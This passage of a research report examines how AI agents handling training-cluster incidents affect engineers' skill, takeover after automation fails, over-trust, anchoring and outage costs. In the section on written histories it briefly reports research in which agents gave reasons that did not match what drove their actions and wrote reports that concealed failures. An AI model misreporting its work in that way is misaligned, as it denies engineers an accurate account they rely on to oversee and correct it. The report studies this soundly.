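The agent also hid differences in skill. Students who knew little about web programming submitted websites as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, and only their answers to the questions afterwards showed the gap in knowledge. A manager who looks at how quickly incidents close would have the same trouble telling which newcomers understand the cluster.

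Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) came closer to testing diagnosis in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* by having people search for faults. Each of the 35 participants wrote one short piece of code by hand, produced a second with a chat assistant, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each piece. Participants found 88.5 percent of the faults in the code they had written by hand, 80 percent in the code made with the assistant, and 66.9 percent in the code they had never seen. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, finding a fault took about 33, 42 and 87 seconds, respectively.

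Working with the assistant therefore left people slightly worse off than doing the job themselves, but much better off than not being involved. For a cluster, this suggests that a newcomer who works through a hang with an agent could learn a fair amount, while one who reads in the morning that the agent fixed it overnight would learn very little. The analogy is loose, though, because participants said they had found many of the faults in their own code by remembering what they had written, which won't help with a hang in somebody else's framework.

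People could judge their own understanding to some extent, since those who rated it higher found faults faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings rated their understanding of the code they had written and the code they had generated the same. Ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done".

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a similar loss of memory among 55 students. Straight after the session, 85 percent of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48 percent of those who had used it. The group without AI also scored higher both times the students were tested. That group spent about 50 percent longer on the work, which may explain part of the difference between the groups.

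Not every study finds a loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 15 participants, in which an assistant improved performance and left understanding of the code about the same, and another with 21, which found no major difference in comprehension. Both are too small to rule out a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin measured.

### AI as a tutor

Experiments on tutoring show more clearly that the effect of AI help on learning depends on its design. Fan's review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), gives most weight to trials that randomly assigned people to different kinds of AI help. In one, Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Compared with students who had no AI, those using an ordinary version did 48 percent better on the practice problems but 17 percent worse on a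 later exam taken without AI. Students using a version that gave hints and withheld solutions did 127 percent better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

The hint-giving tutor avoided the harm but didn't improve the exam results. Other trials found gains. In a 968-person trial by Kumar and colleagues, participants practised empathic communication while an AI judged and coached them, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains lasted for participants who had asked for explanations but not for those who had asked for finished text.

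Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments, two of them on fractions, with 1,222 people. In the first, people who had used an AI solved 57 percent of the problems once they lost access to it, compared with 74 percent for those who never had it. The design may have let weaker participants stay in the AI group by copying answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent. Within the AI group, the 61 percent of people who mostly asked for answers scored 65 percent, while those who asked for hints scored 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI.

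*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment that tested people before and after a phase with optional AI help, also suggests that people learn when they do the thinking themselves and don't when the AI does it. But participants in most of these studies chose how to use the AI, and stronger or keener learners may be more likely to ask for hints. Fan notes that no trial has randomly assigned how much of the thinking people do. More thinking isn't always better, either. In a trial with 329 students, the odds that a student revised their work were about three times as high with direct feedback as with only prompts to reflect. A newcomer facing a stalled 10,000-GPU job may make no progress if the agent answers every question with another question.

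Nearly all of these tests took place within an hour or a few weeks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes better tests, cautions that such experiments don't establish a durable loss of skill. Two studies cover longer periods. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui in which students who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower than others on a surprise test 45 days later. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. He looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as more solutions that were correct on the first try and fewer quick debugging retries. According to Fan's summary, these signs predicted smaller gains in skill for people who used AI in place of practice, but not for people who used it alongside practice. Yao inferred AI use from these patterns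 rather than observing it, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### What happens on call

An on-call newcomer could use an agent in any of these ways. The agent's record of an investigation lists each query and its result, which is more than a senior engineer usually says aloud. The newcomer can also ask about any step, at any hour, without embarrassment. Shadowing has always partly meant watching somebody else diagnose. A newcomer who reads the alert, makes a guess, and then compares it with the agent's account would be doing much of what Google asks of people who shadow a human.

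On-call work pushes engineers the other way, though, because restoring a stalled run comes first and the quickest course is to approve a plausible fix. New engineers can therefore fail to learn to diagnose even if nobody decides to stop training them. Shen and Tamkin put their participants under similar time pressure by telling them to work as fast as they could, and half of the AI users they classified fell into the three low-scoring groups.

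A diagnostic agent also lacks the known answers that the successful tutors had. In the fractions experiments, the researchers gave the AI the solution to each problem in advance, and a teacher can check a mathematics tutor's answers. During a live incident, nobody knows the cause yet. If the agent mistakes a lost cache for a shortage of servers, it teaches the newcomer to make the same mistake, and even good questions will get a fluent explanation of the wrong cause. Closed incidents with confirmed causes are therefore much better material for an AI tutor.

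On this evidence, agents can either improve new engineers' training or remove it, and under ordinary time pressure they will more often remove it. The loss is probably largest where an agent resolves incidents with no engineer involved, and smallest where new engineers must commit to a diagnosis before seeing the agent's. The size of the effect on on-call work is unknown, because answering a quiz on an unfamiliar library is very different from diagnosing a hang across thousands of GPUs.

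Senior engineers facing a new kind of chip have much the same problem as newcomers. Fan points out that a professional learning an unfamiliar tool is a learner again in that area.

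## Taking over from an agent during an incident

Even an engineer whose skills are intact can take over badly. An agent may have been working on the failure for an hour or more before the engineer gets an alert. The engineer may not know what state the job is in, may trust the agent's conclusions too much, or may look only where the agent's first explanation points. The last two problems are easy to confuse, but an engineer who has little trust in the agent can still spend an hour checking its theory instead of looking for other causes.

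### A takeover in the middle of the night

Suppose a training run on 4,000 GPUs stops making progress at 2:10 a.m. Ten minutes later the watchdog timer kills the job, and restart software relaunches it from the last checkpoint. The second attempt hangs 35 minutes later, at 2:55.

This time an agent handles the incident. It finds in the flight-recorder logs that the ranks on two machines were the last to join a collective, concludes that their network cards are failing, and swaps both machines for spares. As a precaution, it also reverses the previous afternoon's change to the data-loading code, and it raises the watchdog's limit from 10 minutes to 30 in case some ranks are only slow. It relaunches the job at 3:20. The job hangs at 3:55, the watchdog kills it at 4:25, and the agent alerts the on-call engineer.

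The engineer first has to find out what state the job is in. The job that stopped at 3:55 differs from the one that stopped at 2:10 in its machines, code and timeout. If nobody restores the old timeout, every later hang will waste an extra 20 minutes before anything reacts.

Next, the engineer needs to know what each change did. The job has run with none of the three changes and with all of them, but not with the other six combinations. The hang came back unchanged, so the changes probably don't matter. If the job had crashed with a new error instead, any of the three could have caused it, and testing the other six combinations at 35 minutes each would take three and a half hours.

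Some evidence may be gone by the time an engineer takes over. A restart wipes whatever the processes kept only in memory, and somebody may have rebooted the two suspect machines or given them to another job. The engineer also needs to know what the agent ruled out, and how. A report that the network is healthy could come from an hour of stress testing or from a single status flag. If silent corruption is possible, the engineer needs to know which checkpoint the agent restarted from and whether anybody compared it with an earlier one.

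How much an engineer has to reconstruct when taking over depends more on what the automation is allowed to change than on how well it diagnoses. Simple restart software leaves less to reconstruct because it runs the same job again. An agent that can only investigate, like AMD's, also leaves the cluster as it was. ByteDance's recovery software follows rules, but it swaps machines and reverses code changes, so the engineer has some reconstruction to do.

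### Losing track of the system

Human factors researchers call a person's understanding of what a system is currently doing "situation awareness". They describe someone who has lost it because automation was doing the work as "out of the loop".

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested how people take over from failed automation, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. After the expert system failed, people who had been out of the loop took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with low awareness of the situation. How much control people had kept while the system was working made a large difference. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that people had shifted from processing information actively to receiving it passively.

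Skills don't have time to fade through disuse in a laboratory experiment, so the result is good evidence that people can do worse at taking over even when they haven't lost skill. It is less clear that the result applies to a night on call, because the participants were present while the expert system worked, but the engineer in the example was asleep. A sleeping engineer knows equally little about the job whether a crude script or a capable agent has been handling it. The experiment fits daytime incidents better, when an engineer who would once have worked through the hang now glances at an agent's messages while doing something else.

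Engineers who take over may lack some knowledge they would have gained before the incident. Great Circle, an incident management consultancy, argued in a 2026 post that engineers learn the current state of their systems as a side effect of operating them. The post gives the example of an auto-scaler, software that adds servers as demand grows. It can start so many servers at once that their connection requests overwhelm the database. The servers time out before they come online, the auto-scaler tries again, and the cycle repeats. To break the cycle, engineers need to understand how scaling behaves, but nobody has thought about that since the auto-scaler took over.

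The post offers no data, and its author sells help with incidents, but the distinction is useful. An engineer may be able to diagnose a hang and still not know that the storage system has been slow since Tuesday, because an agent dealt with the problem each time.

### Does more automation make takeover worse?

If takeover is difficult because people are out of the loop, they should do worse at it as automation does more. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They base it on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two others, which covered 18 studies.

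Each of the 18 studies compared at least two degrees of automation. The team divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage or covered later stages.

The studies measured very different things, from the time people took to find a fault to the accuracy of their decisions, so the team reduced each study to rankings. They ranked the degrees of automation and then the results, treating two results as tied unless they differed significantly. For each study they calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings match completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The averages were:

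| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Operators' own ratings of workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The benefit of automation when it works is much better established than the harm when it breaks down. The tests were one-tailed, meaning they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, and the two harms would no longer be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The rankings also discard the size of each effect, so a laboratory can't tell from a tau of −0.34 whether to expect a delay of two minutes or two hours.

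Individual studies also disagreed. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had a tau of −0.84 for performance after a failure. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which studied intermediate levels of automation meant to keep operators involved, had a tau of 0.03. In the 1999 study, awareness tended to rise with automation.

The most practical claim is that people perform worse after a breakdown if the automation had been choosing actions rather than only analysing information. Among studies that compared these two kinds of system, the average tau for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. On a cluster, an agent crosses this line when it goes from explaining a hang to recommending or applying a fix. The line is plausible but has little evidence behind it, because only two of the six studies in this comparison appear to have measured performance after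 a breakdown, and those two share authors.

### The nuclear control room

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the pooled studies provide little evidence about professionals. Only four of the 18 used participants other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. According to their table, only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after the automation broke down, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation. They add that dropping all four studies would probably make the model better at predicting how students do on tasks they learned in a few hours.

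They also doubt that automation comes in levels at all. They quote a US Federal Aviation Administration report on several airlines that gave their pilots rigid definitions of automation levels and later dropped the definitions. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in different combinations, which don't fall into a single order from less to more automated. The same objection applies to Google's five levels for its agents. The levels clearly define who does what, but they don't predict how well an engineer will do when an agent stops without fixing the problem.

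In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning reported an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope power plant simulator. They varied how much a computerised system helped with the procedures, from no help through three increasing degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on the crews' workload or on their performance when something failed.

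Wickens and colleagues made five objections in their reply:

- The thing that failed was a valve in the plant's pressure relief system. The software that helped with procedures kept working, so the crews never had to take over from failed automation.
- The awareness measure asked which readings were important. It didn't ask what the readings were, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
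- The crews' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in how they handled the failure.
- The study had no measure of routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

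The point about the valve seems the most important. Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier paper included a table of then-unpublished results from what looks like the same experiment. In it, they classified the crews' task performance as routine performance, which is close to how Wickens and colleagues describe it.

The study could also easily have missed a moderate loss because it had only eight crews. With eight crews each working under two conditions, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least a little over one standard deviation, which is large. The finding on awareness doesn't have this problem because it was a clear effect in the other direction, but it depends on a measure that has been fairly criticized.

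In their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning said that the critique misrepresented them on one point, responded to all five objections, and kept their conclusion that there is no good evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. Wickens and colleagues consider the question open and ask for more studies of this kind. Balfe's *Impact of Automation* reports one with expert participants and a complex simulation of three realistic levels of automation. It supported some of the laboratory results, which gives neither side a strong case.

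The two sides of this disagreement mostly studied different events, so for clusters they conflict less than they seem to. In the nuclear experiment, the plant failed while the automation worked, as when an agent correctly helps with a failing training run. The experiment showed no sign that such help makes experts worse. In the lumberjack studies, the automation itself failed, as when an agent misdiagnoses a hang or runs out of things to try and engineers have to take over. Almost all the evidence on this second kind of event comes from studies of students.

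### Trusting the agent too much

Engineers learn how far to trust an agent from all the incidents it works on, but they take over only the ones it didn't resolve. Suppose an agent diagnoses 80 of 100 incidents correctly, and its fix works in 76 of those. Two of the 20 incidents it misdiagnoses clear up anyway after a restart. Engineers take over the remaining 22, and the agent's diagnosis is right in four of them, or 18 percent. An engineer who expects the agent to be right 80 percent of the time, as it is overall, will trust these diagnoses too much. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever right diagnoses lead to working fixes more often than wrong ones do.

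An engineer could correct for this by treating a failed fix as evidence against the diagnosis. This is harder during an incident at 4:30 a.m., partly because a failed fix can also mean that the spare machine was faulty.

Direct evidence on people supervising AI agents has begun to appear, mostly from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. Each person received correct code, defective code that passed the automatic checks, and defective code that failed them. The researchers also recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how their heart rate varied, because a person can be busy without examining anything that matters.

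Participants readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed the silent ones and were frequently very confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had that evidence but misread it.

An engineer called to a stalled training run already knows that something is wrong, so the Python result applies less to the handover in the example than to incidents the agent reports as resolved. If the agent swaps two machines and the job then runs for a day, the checks have in effect passed. No engineer takes over, and a wrong diagnosis stays in the incident record until the same fault returns.

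It is harder to say whether people check less as they keep working with an agent. Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students. One said they examined the system's work at first, then decided to "let it do it" after it had done well. Another accepted output without much thought until the AI cited an article that didn't exist, and then checked more. Some interviewees deliberately checked less on tasks where a mistake would do little harm, which is reasonable. Others thought that under time pressure they might not notice they had stopped checking.

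These are people's recollections of their own habits. The experiment compared kinds of output over a set of tasks, not over months on a rota, so it did not measure a steady decline over repeated sessions, though one is likely.

Agents that ask permission for each step can cause a related problem, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue". Users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. An agent that needed approval for every restart would make few requests on a long run that stalled once a week, but about 60 a day at ByteDance's rate of hangs. Most of those requests would be harmless, and approving them quickly would nearly always be sensible. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and a request that would delete the last good checkpoint looks much like the other 59.

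### Being steered by the first theory

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. The same paper on agents reports that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Unlike over-trust, which affects how hard a person checks a claim, anchoring affects which claims the person thinks of checking.

In the invented incident, the agent's summary would probably describe two machines with failing network cards, their replacement with spares, and a hang that recurred. An engineer who starts from that summary will want to know whether the spares also have bad cards or whether the fault is in a switch that all four machines share. These are sensible questions, but answering them could take until morning.

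Someone who started with only the times would see that both relaunches ran for exactly 35 minutes. Hardware faults are rarely that regular. Both attempts began from the same checkpoint, so a hang at the same point in each suggests a cause within the job, such as a particular stretch of training data. The ranks on the two suspect machines may just have been the ones that received that data. The agent's logs contain everything needed to see this, but the engineer would have to look for it, and nothing in the summary suggests doing so.

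Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that tools meant to support human analysis often unintentionally replace it, turning the person into a passive supervisor. They argue from theory and don't report an experiment. On their view, the engineer still does the analysis when a tool lays out the evidence, but not when it begins with a conclusion.

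The case against worrying about anchoring is that people also anchor without AI, as the pipeline operators in Michigan and Tencent's cluster operators did. If an agent's first theory is right more often than a tired engineer's, anchoring on the agent's theory helps on average. Google's A/B test, in which suggested causes shortened incidents on average, is consistent with this.

But that average covers all incidents, including many where the suggestion was right. Suggestions are wrong more often in the incidents that reach a person after an agent has failed, and the same selection effect applies to trust. An agent also gives every engineer the same starting point. Two people called in separately might have begun from different guesses, one of which might have been right. If both read the same summary, the second opinion is less informative.

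### What a written history hands over

Bainbridge's operators had no record of the automation's reasoning, but an AI agent can leave a timestamped log of every command it ran, every result it received and every change it made. An engineer at 4:30 a.m. can read that the timeout was lengthened at 3:15, whereas a plant operator in 1983 might have had to work out a similar change from how the plant behaved.

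This answers most of the factual questions in the example: which machines, which code, which checkpoint, and the order in which the agent tried things. Aviation cases suggest that such information matters. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues from them that the main task of human factors is to specify how the cockpit shows what the automation is doing, since crews have misunderstood automation that was working as designed.

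One reason to doubt that a record is enough is its length. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that an agent's steps, plans and tool calls are dense, arrive quickly and may be spread over several components. An hour of investigation across thousands of ranks could easily produce more text than an engineer can read while the run is down, so the engineer reads a summary, usually one the agent wrote.

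The same paper cites research in which agents gave reasons that didn't match what had driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. This matters less if ordinary software logs the commands and changes, because the log doesn't depend on the agent's description. Google's separate program for checking actions is well placed to keep this log, though the reasons for each step would still come from the agent.

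Skraaning and Jamieson have also tested whether showing people what automation is doing improves their performance. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), this helped when the automation controlled individual components of a system. A third experiment, on automation that carried out procedures, did not reproduce the benefit, and they advise caution in applying the principle to what they call agent-oriented automation. An agent working through a runbook is much more like the automation that carried out procedures than the kind that controlled components. They did not study language models, and a readable log of an investigation may be a better display than any they tried.

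Over-trust and anchoring would remain problems even with a perfect log. A careful, well-organised account gives an engineer more reason to believe its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is right. It can also make the agent's first theory seem stronger, because the log consists largely of results from queries the agent chose to test that theory. In the Samsung hang, the decisive fact was the number of text blocks on each rank. If an agent had never counted them, its log would not have shown that the count was missing.

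Separating the agent's record of the incident from its interpretation would help. An engineer could read the symptoms, times and list of changes first, then guess the cause before opening the agent's explanation. This takes a few extra minutes at the start of an incident, when somebody is usually asking how soon the run will be back.

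## What slower diagnosis would cost a lab

An engineer who takes ten minutes to form an independent guess keeps thousands of accelerators idle, but the stalled job gets no worse in the meantime. Training differs in this way from much of the work Bainbridge had in mind. She sorted processes by what happens while the operator thinks. She advised automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and thought a person could shut down a process that can safely be left alone for several minutes. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable, which is much harder than shutting a process down. For faults that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

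Slow diagnosis of a failed training run usually has minor consequences. A watchdog timer kills the job and the last checkpoint survives, so the lab pays for extra hours of cluster time without endangering anyone. A lab can therefore tolerate more loss of skill than an airline can.

Meta's engineers expect a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, and each one stalls the job for about 10 minutes, according to *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on swapping in spare machines during training. Even a job that lost no work would spend roughly 10 of every 28 minutes restarting. Jobs also lose any work done since the last checkpoint, which they commonly save every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. If failures arrive at random, a job has only a 16 percent chance of reaching the next checkpoint without one. *PHOENIX* avoids the full restart by replacing the failed part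 while the rest of the job keeps its state. No person could do this by hand 80 times a day, so at that scale engineers can't keep any of the routine work manual.

Stopping and resuming also fails when the checkpoint is bad. If silent corruption began two days before anybody noticed, the lab loses those two days of training as well as the time spent searching, and the accelerators were busy throughout. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, notes that ByteDance's software checks for fivefold jumps in the training error or the gradient, by which time the fault is already corrupting the run. In this case, an engineer who is slow to suspect the hardware does increase the loss.

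### Hours lost, by hand and with an agent

For failures that only stop the job, a simple sum compares what automation saves with what lost skill costs:

hours lost = (routine incidents × hours each) + (hard incidents × hours each × *k*)

Here *k* is the factor by which lost skill lengthens diagnosis. It is 1 for engineers in full practice and 2 for engineers who need twice as long.

A hypothetical lab has 30 routine incidents and one hard one a month. By hand, each routine incident takes 1 hour and the hard one takes 24, so the lab loses 54 hours. An agent cuts each routine incident to 0.2 hours but leaves the hard one to people. If they now take *k* times as long to resolve it, the lab loses 6 + 24*k* hours.

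| Arrangement | Routine hours | Hard hours | Total | Longest outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 30 | 24 | 54 | 24 |
| Agent, *k* = 1 | 6 | 24 | 30 | 24 |
| Agent, *k* = 1.5 | 6 | 36 | 42 | 36 |
| Agent, *k* = 2 | 6 | 48 | 54 | 48 |
| Agent, *k* = 3 | 6 | 72 | 78 | 72 |

The agent is worse on average only if *k* exceeds 2, but the longest outage is longer whenever *k* exceeds 1. The totals are at least realistic, since a loss of 54 hours is 7.5 percent of a 30-day month. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, Meta kept more than 90 percent effective training time on the Llama 3 run, and ByteDance reached 97 percent over three months on 9,600 GPUs.

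The break-even point of 2 depends heavily on the numbers chosen. It equals 1 plus the routine hours saved, divided by the hours that hard incidents take when engineers are in practice. The example assumes that people restart every job by hand, which large laboratories stopped doing before agents arrived. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a median recovery time of 9.7 minutes with ordinary restart software, less than the 0.2 hours (12 minutes) assumed for the agent. An agent that made 30 such recoveries a month instantaneous would save less than five hours, and the break-even *k* would be 1.2. The only controlled measurement of time saved by an agent is Google's, which found a 10 percent saving on cloud incidents. That rate would save three hours on the 30 manual incidents and put the break-even at about 1.13.

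So an agent at a large laboratory is worth using only if it saves time on the hard incidents. Suppose it solves half of them in 4 hours each and people take 24*k* hours on each of the others. The average hard incident then takes 2 + 12*k* hours, compared with 24 by hand, so the agent saves time on average as long as *k* is below about 1.8. If it solves two-thirds, the limit rises to about 2.7. But *k* probably rises as well, since engineers then get only a third of the practice on hard incidents that they would get without the agent.

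An agent can also waste time before it gives up. *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (2026) proposes a faster way to recover jobs and calculates the time saved with a similar equation, which subtracts a penalty for each failure the method can't help with and the overhead of running it. In its example, monitoring takes 173 seconds a day and each successful recovery saves 1,099 seconds, so one success every 6.3 days offsets the monitoring time. In the invented laboratory, an agent that worked on the hard incident for two hours before calling anyone would lower the break-even *k* from 2 to 1.92. That loss is small if the agent leaves the cluster unchanged, but any changes it makes could also raise *k*.

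The average is a poor guide when hard incidents are rare. If the same laboratory has one hard incident a year instead of one a month, the agent saves 288 routine hours over the year. The agent then saves time overall until *k* reaches 13, which means a 13-day outage. As hard incidents become rarer, the agent becomes easier to justify on average, but that justification allows a longer outage. This illustrates Bainbridge's final irony, because engineers who rarely face hard incidents also get the least practice.

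### What an hour costs

The Llama 3 run used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an H100 rental price of $2.95 per GPU-hour at the end of November 2026. The article doesn't name its data source, but the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has a similar figure of $2.82. At $2.95, a stalled hour on a cluster that size costs about $48,000. The 54 hours in the example would cost $2.6 million, the 30 hours with an agent and no lost skill about $1.4 million, and the 78 hours at a *k* of 3 $3.8 million.

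Companies that rent by the hour without a contract pay more. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its H100 price to $4.50 an hour from 1 October. At that price, the stalled hour would cost about $74,000. Prices for newer chips are less certain. SemiAnalysis's tables, which end in April 2026, list the B200 at $3.68, while EconoTimes gives $9.52 for late November. Part of the gap may be a real price rise, since Nebius now charges $8.50, but the two figures probably also measure different things.

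Rent approximates the value of what the laboratory could have done with the chips, so it overstates the loss if other jobs can use them during the outage and understates it if the delay itself matters. A laboratory that has left a day of slack before a release, or before its reservation on a rented cluster ends, loses only the rent in a 24-hour outage, but a 72-hour outage makes it two days late. The last column of the table matters mainly because long outages cause missed dates, while the total rent is the same whether the hours come in one block or thirty.

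### The claim that AI doubles recovery times

The calculation needs a value for *k*, and nobody has measured one on a training cluster. Experiments on people taking over from failed automation show at best that they do worse, and don't give an effect size that would carry over to a cluster. One figure in circulation comes from *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a conference talk about incidents in software companies by J. Paul Reed, who manages incident operations at Chime, a US financial technology company. The summary above the talk's transcript refers to "why over-reliance on AI can double recovery times".

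The talk supports this with one example. A team was moving a service from Java to Go, with both versions running. The Go version didn't handle an unusual case and left some data untagged, which caused an incident. The responders didn't know Go, and the person who had written the service had left long before, so they asked an AI tool to translate the relevant piece of Java. The translation had no unit tests, because nobody asked for any, and the responders struggled to review it. Deploying it caused a second incident, and cleaning up took days.

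Reed estimates that this made the incident two to three times as long, but adds, "I can't prove that." He got the case from other practitioners and did not work on the incident. The abstract of *The Ironies of AI²* (2026), a version he gave at a reliability engineering conference in March, contains no measurement either.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure *k*, because the team had never known Go and so hadn't lost that skill through automation. The AI tool let them attempt a repair they couldn't check. Reed thinks the person coordinating the response would have found someone who knew Go if the team had said it was using AI. A similar problem exists on training clusters, where an on-call engineer with an agent can now patch a communication library they have never read.

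Reed's remarks bear more directly on the number of incidents, which the sum holds fixed. He says that the main effect of AI on his working life is more incidents, because companies generate more code. Palcuie similarly fears that cheap software will become so complicated that it cancels out every improvement in tools. In the invented laboratory, a second hard incident each month would bring the total with the agent back to 54 hours even if nobody had lost any skill.

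### One engineer's skill and the team's

Individual engineers can lose much of their skill without slowing the lab, as long as someone else still has it. Suppose four engineers can be called to a hard incident, each independently has a 90 percent chance of still knowing how to solve it, and any one of them could solve it alone. The team then fails only when all four have forgotten, which happens once in 10,000 cases.

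The hardest incidents may require several engineers' knowledge at once. Lorin Hochstein writes in *Synthesis is harder than analysis*, on the blog Surfing Complexity, that engineers cope with large systems by splitting them into components, so each person has to understand only one. This works until a failure comes from an interaction between components. Then nobody understands the whole system, and the responders have to combine what each of them knows. If the four engineers each hold a different piece of the knowledge needed, and each has a 90 percent chance of still remembering it, the chance that the team still has every piece is 0.9 to the fourth power, or 66 percent.

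The storage problem on Lablup's cluster followed this pattern, as did the Samsung hang on a smaller scale, which was caused by data preparation but appeared at a checkpoint.

Hochstein doubts that AI tools for reliability engineers will help here, arguing that agents will struggle where the best people do. This seems hasty, since people struggle partly because no one has time to read every component, and an agent can read all of them in an evening. A better reason for doubt is that accuracy in the microservice tests fell as the path from fault to symptom got longer.

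### Outages that take the agent down too

Even skilled engineers can struggle if their tools fail when the cluster does. Part of Palcuie's job is to fix Claude when it is down, without Claude's help, so he has to start from the dashboards he now checks second.

The lab loses little time if the agent's outages are unrelated to the cluster's. In the invented laboratory, an agent that is down for one day a month misses one routine incident, and the laboratory loses an extra 0.8 hours. The danger is that the same failure affects both the agent and the cluster. An agent needs a running model, a login service, a network and a log database, and a large cloud failure can take out several of these while also stalling the training job.

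The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 shows how such failures spread. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program wrote plans listing the current addresses, and three copies of another applied them. Each copy checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in place. While one copy was running very slowly, a second applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the second copy deleted that plan as out of date. This emptied DynamoDB's main address in the affected region and left its records in a state that no copy could update, so people had to repair them by hand.

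The engineers found the source within 50 minutes. They took another 37 minutes to apply temporary fixes that restored key internal tools, which AWS says "unblocked further recovery". The addresses were back by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the start.

The system that manages AWS's physical servers had meanwhile lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to them all at once, fell behind, timed out and queued the same work again. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several fixes before they cut the incoming work and restarted parts of the system at 4:14 a.m. New servers had trouble starting or connecting until the early afternoon, 14 hours after the outage began.

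Some automation made matters worse. Health checks failed on new machines whose network settings hadn't arrived, so software repeatedly removed healthy equipment from service and restored it until engineers switched off part of the automation. When login credentials expired at Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service, software tried to replace the underlying servers, but no replacements could start and clusters became unusable. Restart software that swaps out suspect machines could stall a training run in the same way.

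Servers that were already running stayed healthy, so a training run in that region could have continued until its next failure. At Llama 3's failure rate, it would have had four or five failures in those 14 hours, and it would have needed spare servers that were already running to recover from them.

AWS's account doesn't mention AI agents or give any sign that the engineers had lost any skill, and fifty minutes is quick for finding a fault that nobody had seen before. The outage is better evidence for a different kind of fragility, in which one automatic system breaks several others and the people repairing them have to fix their own tools first. A lab can reduce its exposure by running the diagnostic agent on another supplier's model in another region, but the agent will still be no use if it can't log in or read the logs.

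### The same mistake on every shift

Engineers who work separately make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three engineers on successive shifts each have an independent 60 percent chance of correctly diagnosing a stalled run. All three are wrong about 6 percent of the time. If they all instead follow one agent's diagnosis, which is right 80 percent of the time, each shift is right more often, but all three are wrong 20 percent of the time. The typical incident becomes shorter, while incidents that all three shifts misdiagnose become about three times as common.

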